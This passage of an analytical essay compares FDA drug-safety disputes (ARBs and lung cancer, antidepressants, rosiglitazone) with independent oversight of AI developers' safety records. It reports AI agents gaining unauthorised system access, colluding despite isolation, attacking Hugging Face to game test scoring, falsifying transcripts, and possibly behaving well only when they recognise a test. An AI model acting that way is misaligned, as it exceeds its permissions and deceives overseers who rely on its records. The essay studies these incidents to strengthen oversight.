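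His managers also had reason to discount his warnings. He had already questioned several other major drugs, and in July 2014 he reported signs of extra lung cancer with mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, another group of heart drugs. In the Entresto review he asked the FDA to examine ACE inhibitors in the same way. A sceptical manager might conclude that Marciniak finds lung cancer wherever he applies his method, although all three groups of drugs act on the same hormone system and could plausibly share a side effect.

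A poor record makes a new alarm less likely to be right, but even an unlikely alarm can justify a short check. Suppose Marciniak had only a one in ten chance of being right about ARBs. His stratified result implies about 500 extra lung cancers a year per million users, so the expected harm would still be 50 cases a year per million. That would easily justify several weeks' work if the answer could change what the FDA did. But Unger doubted that even a relative risk of 1.3 would lead to a regulatory decision, so he had little reason to value a second count.

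Frightening patients is another harm, and perhaps the most serious one. The division feared that publicity about Entresto's possible effects on the mind, a risk it considered "purely theoretical", would put patients off a drug that could keep them alive. A cancer warning on ARBs could do the same on a much larger scale, because some people would stop taking their tablets without switching to anything else.

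Unger ordered the study of mental effects despite the publicity, so this concern did not always prevail. Cancer was harder to study because detecting a modest increase would take an enormous trial. The fear of alarming patients is a good reason to avoid a hasty warning. But once the Wall Street Journal had reported the allegation in May 2013, that fear was a weak reason to keep the April memos unpublished, since the managers had presumably explained in them why patients need not worry.

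### What a dissenter needs

Marciniak had most of what he needed to make a case, but much less of what he needed to get it tested.

| Condition | Marciniak's position |
|---|---|
| The underlying records | Full data for 16 of the 31 trials in the official analysis |
| The skill to analyse them | Long experience with large heart trials |
| A permanent record | A signed review that nobody could alter or remove |
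| Publication | More than two years late, in the file of another drug |
| A mandate | None, so he had no assigned time and no second reader |
| A vote | None, since he could only recommend |
| A neutral referee | None, since the officials who had closed the case also judged the recount |
| A detailed published reply | None to the recount in Stockbridge's 2015 memo or in the project manager's summary of Unger's |

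The lack of a vote is the easiest of these to defend. If any reviewer could force a warning onto a label, one mistaken analysis could lead millions of people to stop taking a useful drug. A mandate matters because it affects the quality of the evidence as well as the reviewer's morale. With a colleague and a few more weeks, Marciniak could have filled the gaps that came from working alone.

A published reply would have taken the least work. The managers had already written their memos, so the FDA would only have needed to remove any confidential information and release them. Doctors could then have compared the two arguments.

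A neutral referee would have taken more resources and was optional. The 2009 guide recommends outside experts and advisory committees as good practice but does not require a centre to use either. The FDA held no advisory meeting on Entresto because, according to the project manager's overview, the drug "does not raise significant safety or efficacy issues". Marciniak's review disputed the claim about safety.

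## Sending disputed cases to an independent panel

In two other safety disputes, the FDA had outside doctors re-classify the events, which it never did for ARBs. In 2004, experts recruited by Columbia University re-read reports of possible suicidal behaviour in trials of antidepressants in young people. Their work largely supported an FDA epidemiologist whose managers had considered his conclusion premature. Some years later, doctors at Duke University re-read the heart attacks, strokes and deaths in a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Marciniak was the dissenter in that case, and Duke's results did not support his charge of biased handling.

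### Antidepressants and suicidal behaviour, 2003 to 2004

In May 2003, British regulators warned about antidepressants in children. The FDA then reviewed trials of eight of the drugs and, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Now Urges Caution On SSRI Use in Children*, saw a preliminary "excess of reports" of suicidality (suicidal thoughts or behaviour) on several of them. Andrew Mosholder, a senior epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, analysed the trial data and concluded that the drugs raised the risk. His managers kept that conclusion off the agenda when the agency's outside advisers met on 2 February 2004.

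The managers' worry about the data was reasonable. Drug companies had chosen and labelled the events, and Thomas Laughren, who led the FDA's psychiatric drug team, wrote that "a very broad net had been cast", as PsychiatryOnline reported. Kelly Posner of Columbia later gave the advisers examples, which are recorded in FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004). A girl slapping herself in the face had been labelled a suicidal event. But an investigator had filed a ten-year-old's suicide attempt as a "personality disorder", so the labels could understate a risk as well as exaggerate one.

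Doubts about how the events had been classified justified re-classifying them, but were a weak reason to keep Mosholder's conclusion from advisers who could have weighed it with that caveat. The advisers recommended a warning anyway, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Deliberates Suicidality in Children on Antidepressants*. In March the FDA asked for drug labels telling doctors to monitor patients closely. It also obtained patient-level data from the makers of nine antidepressants and, according to MDedge, hired Columbia to classify the events that Mosholder had analysed first.

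Columbia's experts reviewed 427 events and disagreed with the companies about 40 of them. They added 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had not identified and rejected 12 that the companies had identified. The other two were deliberate self-injuries without suicidal intent, which the companies had classified differently. Half of the additions were suicidal thoughts, and only one was an attempt.

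FDA staff then recalculated the risk from the new classifications. For five of the drugs, Psychiatric Times reported a risk of 3.8% on the drug and 2.1% on placebo, a ratio of about 1.8. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panels Urge Strong Warnings on Antidepressants* put the increase across all nine drugs at two or three young people in every hundred. In September, 15 of 23 advisers supported a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and the FDA ordered it in October. The warning put the average risk at 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo; there were no suicides in the trials.

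Mosholder had been right about the direction of the effect, and at the September meeting he compared his analysis with the official one. The re-classification changed fewer than one label in ten, so its main value was to answer the objection that the events might not be suicidal. Getting that answer took about seven months. Withholding Mosholder's conclusion did not keep doctors calm in the meantime. PsychiatryOnline's *SSRI Prescriptions to Youth On Decline Since February* (2004) reported that prescriptions to young people began to fall soon after the February meeting.

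### Rosiglitazone and the RECORD trial, 2010 to 2013

In 2007 Steven Nissen, who later called for the ARB review, pooled 42 mostly short trials and linked rosiglitazone to 43% more heart attacks. The drug, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, had been the world's best-selling treatment for type 2 diabetes. The company's main defence was RECORD, a trial that followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and found no overall increase in deaths or heart-related hospital stays. But RECORD was open-label, meaning patients and their doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone.

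Marciniak read 549 case report forms from 56 of the trial's sites. He found missing outcomes, missing information and disputed classifications, which he reported favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. At an advisory meeting in July 2010 he called the design "completely inappropriate and biased", according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. Ellis Unger replied that the FDA took the concerns very seriously, but called the evidence of bias "exploratory". Nancy Geller, of the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, thought reclassifying every event was one of the few ways to get anything useful from the trial.

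The FDA took up that idea. In September 2010 it restricted the drug. It also told GlaxoSmithKline to commission an independent re-adjudication, in which a new group of doctors would judge the events again, as Cardiovascular Business reported in *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. The company hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) compares Duke's results with the original ones. Each pair of counts in the table gives rosiglitazone first and the comparison drugs second.

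| Outcome | Original counts | Original hazard ratio (95% interval) | Duke counts | Duke hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 and 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68 and 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 and 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 50 and 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Death from cardiovascular or unknown causes | 60 and 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 88 and 96 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
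| Any of the above | 154 and 165 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 181 and 188 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
| Death from any cause | 136 and 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139 and 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The events that Duke added are the best test of Marciniak's charge. Duke counted 11 heart attacks and 11 strokes that the original panel had not. Of these 22 events, 12 were in patients on rosiglitazone and 10 were in the comparison group. If the original handling had hidden events at the four-to-one ratio Marciniak reported, 17 or 18 of them should have been in the rosiglitazone group. His ratio also covered problems such as missing information, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Still, a nearly even split is hard to reconcile with a strong bias in how the company processed its reports.

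Duke's results did not rule out the possibility that the drug causes heart attacks. The confidence interval for heart attacks extends to 1.59, so it includes the 43% increase that Nissen reported in 2007.

Unger, Norman Stockbridge and a third official, Robert Temple, dismissed Marciniak's renewed criticism in a memo of 14 May 2013. They called Duke's mortality data "reassuring" and complained that he had insulted colleagues. The trade publication RPM Report's *Memo To File* reprinted the memo. According to NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013), Marciniak had argued that Duke was unreliable because of its industry funding, and had brought up a disgraced Duke researcher with no connection to the institute. These were poor arguments, but he made a much better one at the advisory meeting on 5 June, five days after the Wall Street Journal story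 about ARBs. He pointed out that Duke depended on outcome data from the people who had run RECORD, as Los Angeles Times' *Avandia review by FDA examines whether dangers were overdrawn* (2013) reported.

The next day, 19 of the 26 advisers voted to loosen or remove the restrictions, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013). The FDA lifted the limits on prescribing that November. It ended the remaining safety programme in December 2015, when it reported no new relevant safety information (FDA, 2015). Nissen called the 2013 decision "regulatory hubris" in the *BMJ*. The decision affected few patients by then, because annual American prescriptions for the drug had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

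### How to run a panel

Columbia and Duke followed similar procedures. Posner described Columbia's to the advisers, and *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes Duke's in detail.

| Step | Columbia | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cases | Events the companies had flagged, plus all accidental injuries and serious adverse events | Computer search of the trial database, then a search of the paper records by hand |
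| Hide information | Drug, company, treatment group, other medicines, diagnosis and original label | Patient's identity, treatment group and other diabetes drugs |
| Assign readers | Nine experts, three for each event | 22 physicians, normally two for each event |
| Resolve disagreements | Discussion until all three agreed, otherwise "indeterminate" | Committee of at least three, deciding by consensus |

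The search has to go beyond the cases already counted. A panel that re-reads only the events a company has flagged can remove cases but not add them. The Columbia review would have missed 26 cases that way. The people who choose which files go to the panel should not know which treatment each patient received either, or their choices could bias the result.

Readers who see the original label may defer to it, which is why Columbia removed labels as well as drug names. Someone other than the readers should remove them. According to BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013), Karen Mahoney, an FDA diabetes reviewer, objected that Marciniak had presented his 2010 reading of RECORD as blinded when it was not. He had apparently blacked out the treatments himself and then judged the same cases. His plan for the ARB recount was open to a milder form of this objection, because he was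 to remove the treatment codes himself.

Written definitions matter most for cases with thin records. Columbia told its readers to decide what was probable, not merely possible. RECORD's rules counted a death from an unknown cause as cardiovascular. When a patient with cancer had died after a long gap in the records, the original panel tended to blame the cancer, while Duke tended to call the cause unknown. Duke counted 184 cardiovascular or unknown deaths, compared with 131 originally, mainly because it classified more deaths as unknown. Many of the extra deaths probably had nothing to do with the heart, which may be why the hazard ratio moved closer to 1, from 0.84 to 0.90.

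Two or more people should read each case independently, so that the organisers can measure how often they agree. All three Columbia readers agreed at once on 366 of the 427 events. Simple percentages can flatter a panel, however, because readers who put most events in the same category will often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

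The panel and the companies agreed on whether 91% of the events were possibly suicidal. They disagreed on 38, made up of the 26 additions and the 12 rejections. Posner reported a kappa of 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That implies chance alone would have produced agreement on about 61% of the events: (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

A panel also needs a rule for handling disagreements before it sees any cases. At Columbia, the three experts who had rated a disputed event discussed it, with a fourth expert leading the discussion. One rater sometimes persuaded the other two, which a simple majority vote would have prevented. If they still disagreed, the event was classified as indeterminate. The FDA left indeterminate events out of its main calculation and included them in a second one, so its advisers could check whether they changed the result.

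Reviewing a random sample of cases a second time shows how reliable the panel's decisions are. A Duke committee reviewed 100 suspected heart attacks and strokes again without seeing the first verdicts, and reversed one. It also reviewed 25 deaths again and changed the assigned cause in two. That is 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

A random sample would also have been an easy first test of Marciniak's ARB recount. Two oncologists could have read 100 of his possible lung cancer cases, including some he had rejected, without knowing how he had classified them or which treatment each patient had received. Even re-reading all the cases would probably have taken less work than Duke's review of 2,210 suspected events, because Marciniak's main result was based on 805 patients.

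### What a panel cannot repair

An independent panel can correct an event's classification only if someone recorded the event. Duke counted 68 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 60 in the comparison group. Suppose that RECORD's doctors, who knew which drug each patient was taking, had failed to report another 17 on rosiglitazone and none in the comparison group. The true totals would be 85 and 60, a ratio of about 1.4, which is close to Nissen's estimate. Duke's reviewers could not have noticed the missing heart attacks, because they would have had no records of them.

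There is no direct evidence that this happened. Fewer patients died on rosiglitazone, which is some evidence against a large hidden harm, because a death is much harder to overlook than a mild heart attack. But the FDA's reviewers accepted the general point. One praised Duke's work on the deaths and still wrote that RECORD's design "irreparably hampers" any firm conclusion about the drug's heart risk. The ARB trials were better suited to a panel in this respect, because most were double-blind.

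Missing follow-up is almost as difficult to fix. Duke sent 197 requests to trial sites for more information about unclear events. Only 42 produced anything new, and nine changed a verdict. Some research groups had disbanded, and some countries' rules prevented access to the records. The effort added 328 patient-years of follow-up for deaths, about 1.3% of the total. Duke still could not determine the cause of 120 of the 314 deaths it reviewed, and about one patient in six had incomplete follow-up for heart attacks and strokes. An organisation loses more of this information the longer it waits to convene a panel.

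Re-reading an old trial also cannot replace running a better one. Mahaffey and colleagues wrote that a large double-blind trial would be the definitive way to measure the heart-attack risk. GlaxoSmithKline had begun one, TIDE, but the FDA ended it in September 2010. According to MDedge, Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, said re-adjudicating RECORD should provide the answers the agency needed. Stopping TIDE spared patients a drug that might have been harming them, but it left the FDA relying on a trial that could not settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks.

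The choice of panel can also undermine trust in its result. GlaxoSmithKline paid for Duke's review, supplied the trial data and removed the treatment information from the files. No member of the original panel judged cases for Duke, but the panel's chairman, Michel Komajda, and the chairman of RECORD's steering committee, Philip Home, co-wrote both papers about the review. In 2012 the company had pleaded guilty to failing to report certain Avandia safety data to the FDA, including data from RECORD, according to the Los Angeles Times. These facts don't show that Duke's doctors misjudged a case, but they are a good reason for someone other than the company to collect and prepare the files. The same concern arises when an AI developer chooses which transcripts its outside reviewers see.

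A regulator is not automatically neutral either. By a rough count in NEJM, 16 of the 33 advisers from 2010 were not on the 2013 panel, and most of those 16 had voted to restrict rosiglitazone or withdraw it. Nissen had accused the FDA of choosing the new panel to whitewash its own role in the affair. In the antidepressant case, the FDA hired Columbia and removed the drug names itself, after its managers had held back Mosholder's conclusion. But Columbia's readers had taken no part in the industry's trials of depression in young people, and their classifications led to a result that supported Mosholder, so it was hard to accuse the FDA of buying a convenient answer. The agency could have hired a panel the same way for the ARB trials whose patient records it already held.

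## Who holds the underlying records, in drug trials and at AI developers

The FDA could have given an outside panel the patient records of 16 large ARB trials without asking a drug company for more data. An AI developer's test records usually exist only on its own computers, so an outside panel would need the developer's cooperation to read any of them.

### Access to the ARB records

A company that runs a drug trial keeps the complete set of records. Hospitals also keep their own charts, so a reviewer who doubts an entry can sometimes check it against them, as Duke tried to do for RECORD. The FDA receives patient-level data mostly when a company wants approval for a drug or a new use. For about half of the 31 trials in its ARB analysis, the agency had only the companies' totals.

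Outsiders got only the pooled results. Sipahi recounts that the FDA received a request at a public meeting in November 2013 to release the details of all its safety meta-analyses, starting with the one on ARBs. He supported the request in a letter that December, but as far as he knows, the FDA did not release even the totals for each trial in response.

Keeping patient records confidential makes sense because a hospital, a diagnosis and a date of death can identify someone even without a name. A table with a few totals per trial poses little of that risk, and it would have let Sipahi see which trials made the FDA's lung cancer result lower than his own.

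For his 2022 paper he relied instead on the totals that the ARB Trialists Collaboration had published for each trial. This industry-supported group had given the public more information than the FDA had. He still had no figure for how consistently patients in one small trial took their tablets, so he used the average from the other trials.

Steven Nissen told The Hospitalist that the European Medicines Agency also has access to patient-level data. If so, staff at both the FDA and the European agency could repeat Marciniak's count without a company's permission.

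### Records at an AI developer

An AI developer trains a model, runs most of the safety tests on it and stores the transcripts. It also writes the rule for grading them and publishes a risk report based partly on the results. No regulator receives the transcripts by default.

| | ARB trials | An AI developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests? | Drug companies, through hospital doctors | The developer |
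| Who has the full records? | The companies, and the FDA for many trials | The developer |
| Who decided what counted as a case? | Mostly the companies | The developer |
| Who drew the official conclusion? | The FDA | The developer |
| Who else has original records? | Hospitals | Usually nobody |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the company that makes the Claude models, is typical of this arrangement. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues through a series of numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the document is 186 pages long and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low"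 to "low". Readers can examine the reasoning, but they depend on Anthropic's description of most of the evidence.

A developer can also misjudge what is in its own files. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

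As with the missing "lung carcinomas" in the FDA's count, the search left out a group of records, and nobody could have discovered that from the totals. Anthropic found the omission because an outsider was about to read the files, and it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

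Marciniak's search for cancers also began with a wide first pass, followed by a closer reading. But he did the reading himself, whereas Anthropic used one of its own models to judge the behaviour of other models, which was hard to avoid with 9.2 million transcripts. A Claude model might overlook the same things as other Claude models, so it would be worth having people or another company's model re-read a sample.

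### An example with 10,000 runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the new version of its model deceives users more often than the old one. It gives each version 10,000 programming jobs, and the model ends each job with a report to the user. Under a narrow rule, a run counts as deceptive only if the report contradicts the log, for example by claiming that a test passed when it failed. A broader rule also counts reports that leave out a failure the model noticed. The counts and ratios below are invented.

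| Rule | Old version | New version | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 52 | 1.30 | 0.86 to 1.96 |
| Broad | 90 | 130 | 1.44 | 1.10 to 1.89 |

The intervals come from the same approximation as the one for PARADIGM-HF.

The developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant increase in deception under the narrow rule, even though the same 20,000 runs show an increase under the broad rule that chance would not easily explain. A reader who has only the narrow totals cannot work out the broad ones, because the developer counted the additional 128 runs (50 from the old version and 78 from the new) among the honest ones.

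The broad rule isn't automatically the better one. A model may leave out a failure because it fixed the problem a minute later and the user had no reason to care. Someone would have to read the 128 runs, preferably without knowing which version produced them. Two possible outcomes are:

| What the readers confirm among the extra runs | Old version | New version | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
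|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deceptive runs from each version | 80 | 92 | 1.15 | 0.85 to 1.55 |
| 45 from the old version and 73 from the new | 85 | 125 | 1.47 | 1.12 to 1.94 |

The developer's reassuring conclusion would be reasonable if the readers confirmed 40 from each version, but a dissenting reviewer would have a strong case if they confirmed 45 and 73. No one could tell from the published totals which of these is true.

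A random sample of 300 runs from the old version would contain only about one of the 40 that the narrow rule flags. The reader would do better to read the transcripts of all the flagged and borderline runs, plus a random sample of the rest to look for cases that both rules missed. The files should also show when the developer wrote each rule. If it tried both and then reported the one with the more favorable result, Unger's objection to Marciniak's choice of trials would apply to it too.

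An AI developer can repeat a test much more easily than a drug company can. If it ran 40,000 jobs per version and the rates stayed the same, the interval would run from 1.06 to 1.60 even under the narrow rule. But an outsider would need access to both versions and to the test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has said that reproducing a test may also require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A new test also cannot replace the records of a past event, such as a security incident.

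### Reviews based on the developer's documents

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. For a March 2026 review on possible sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR received answers to its questions, a draft of an internal review, and passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public (METR, 2026).

A reviewer can sometimes find a weakness without transcripts. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, because its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

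In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the August report using only its internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

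The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld the examples because they made it look worse, but it means that a careful member of the public would have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes in response to its comments. But they worked from Anthropic's account of its evidence, so they could criticise the argument but could not check the underlying records. That puts them closer to Sipahi's position than to Marciniak's.

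### METR at OpenAI

METR had much closer access after agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works), and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

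They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI could have published these counts in a table, but outsiders could not have checked the conclusion about motive without reading the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI expanded access when the investigators asked for more. The investigators went back a second time with questions about how the company had put the datasets together, and a third time because their draft had pointed out gaps in the transcripts. The final set was still slightly incomplete. It was also too large for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

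The transcripts had another problem that patient records do not have, because the agents under investigation could alter them. Agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though all the cases METR saw were minor. An investigator who relies on transcripts therefore needs an independent record of what the model did, such as logs from the computers it used.

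OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and its scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

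METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. Marciniak's managers could refuse him time, but he did not have to worry that a drug company would respond to his review by cutting off his access to the records.

A fuller investigation would look for the cause of the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The evidence would include training records, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

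### Reviewers inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than OpenAI had. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them with the examiners who work inside large banks.

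Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in categories it defined beforehand. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories.

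METR published two results of this deeper access on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for them.

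The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can see from that list how much they are missing, but not whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it. An outside reviewer's word is quite good evidence that a document exists or a number is correct, but weaker evidence for a judgement other experts might have made differently, like those Marciniak and Unger disagreed about.

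Some critics don't think METR is independent enough to rely on even for the facts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth during the OpenAI investigation. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

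METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge that it merely approves what Anthropic does. It called the company's February argument inadequate and its August evidence on misalignment insufficient. The objection about staff is harder to answer. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 600 years of working days to read 481 million. They have to sample or rely on AI tools, and Anthropic missed a set of transcripts, which shows how such a search can fail.

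The objection about authority is also sound. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily in the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and a company could have withdrawn without public notice. This could bias the results, as the missing trials that worried Marciniak could, because the company with the most to hide has the most reason to leave. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of a risk report. The trust had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared.

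### Two accounts of one test incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of AI models. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Because the institute had run the test, a government body held original transcripts that Anthropic would need to study the incident.

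In October, the institute published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The institute and Anthropic agreed on much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested. The institute said no harm resulted, but Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

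They disagreed about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic may have improved their training, or the newer models may have been more likely to realise that they were being tested. When the institute replayed the scenario, the newer models misbehaved less and also said more often that they were in a test. If they behave well only when they recognise a test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

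The transcripts can help with this question but may not settle it. An analyst could compare the runs in which a model mentioned being tested with the runs in which it didn't. If the newer models behaved equally well in both groups, better training would be the more likely explanation. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down, and the second group could include such runs. The training records could also help by showing whether Anthropic had trained the newer models on similar situations. Those records belong to Anthropic, so even a government body with its own transcripts would depend on the company for part of the evidence.

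Separate access was still valuable. If the institute had received just Anthropic's summary, the public might have heard only one explanation for the improvement and had no reason to doubt it.

### Reasons for keeping the records secret

User privacy is the strongest reason for withholding transcripts of ordinary use. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and deleting their names does not make these conversations anonymous. But privacy is a weak reason for withholding safety tests, which usually involve no real user. Anthropic says the 481 million transcripts it searched were mainly tests, training exercises and logs of AI agents, so it could probably give most of them to an outside reviewer without exposing a customer.

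Developers are also right that some transcripts are dangerous to publish. A record of a model finding a weakness in real software could help a criminal exploit it, and a detailed description of a failed safeguard could help someone get around it. This is a reason to limit who sees the files, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from everyone outside the company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Each extra copy still creates some risk of a leak, which is a reason for reviewers to work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI.

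Trade secrets are harder to judge. A model's reasoning could help a competitor copy the model, and figures on computing power could reveal a company's plans. Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might accept this as a safety reason as well as a commercial one. But a developer could use the same argument to withhold almost anything interesting it knows about its own research, and the company that benefits from the secrecy decides when the argument applies.

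The FDA blacked out one trial in Marciniak's review but left his totals and the other ten results readable. A developer could similarly hide the content of its tests and still publish the number of runs, the grading rule, the counts under a narrower and a broader rule, and how often two readers had agreed. In the invented example, these figures would show that the increase depends on the rule without giving any transcripts to a competitor or a criminal.

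### Audit and incident-reporting laws

New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. California has required published frameworks since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

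The developer writes both the safety framework and the incident reports that New York requires. These documents may give a regulator a reason to ask for more, but requiring them does not by itself give the regulator the transcripts. They are closer to the summaries that drug companies sent the FDA for its ARB analysis than to the patient records that Marciniak used.

A short reporting deadline also helps only after someone has noticed the incident. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, about seven months later. A developer that searches poorly for incidents could comply with a 72-hour rule and still leave the public uninformed for most of a year.

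Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. The requirement addresses part of Gyges's objection, because a company can end an agreement with METR but cannot opt out of a legal duty.

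How much an audit can settle depends on which records the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor could read policies and interview staff to confirm that a company followed its own safety framework. To test a disputed finding like the one in the invented example, the auditor would need the transcripts, the grading rule and its earlier versions, and permission to apply a different rule. An annual audit also does not by itself give the state a copy of the records, so a government employee who doubted the result could not simply reopen the files as Marciniak did.

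Anthropic and other developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.

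## Challenging an official safety conclusion inside an AI developer

Safety staff at an AI developer can often read the transcripts that METR had to ask for. That gives them an advantage over Marciniak, who had full data for only about half of the trials in the FDA's analysis. The employer's rules mostly determine what happens when one of them disagrees with the official conclusion.

### Who writes, reviews and decides

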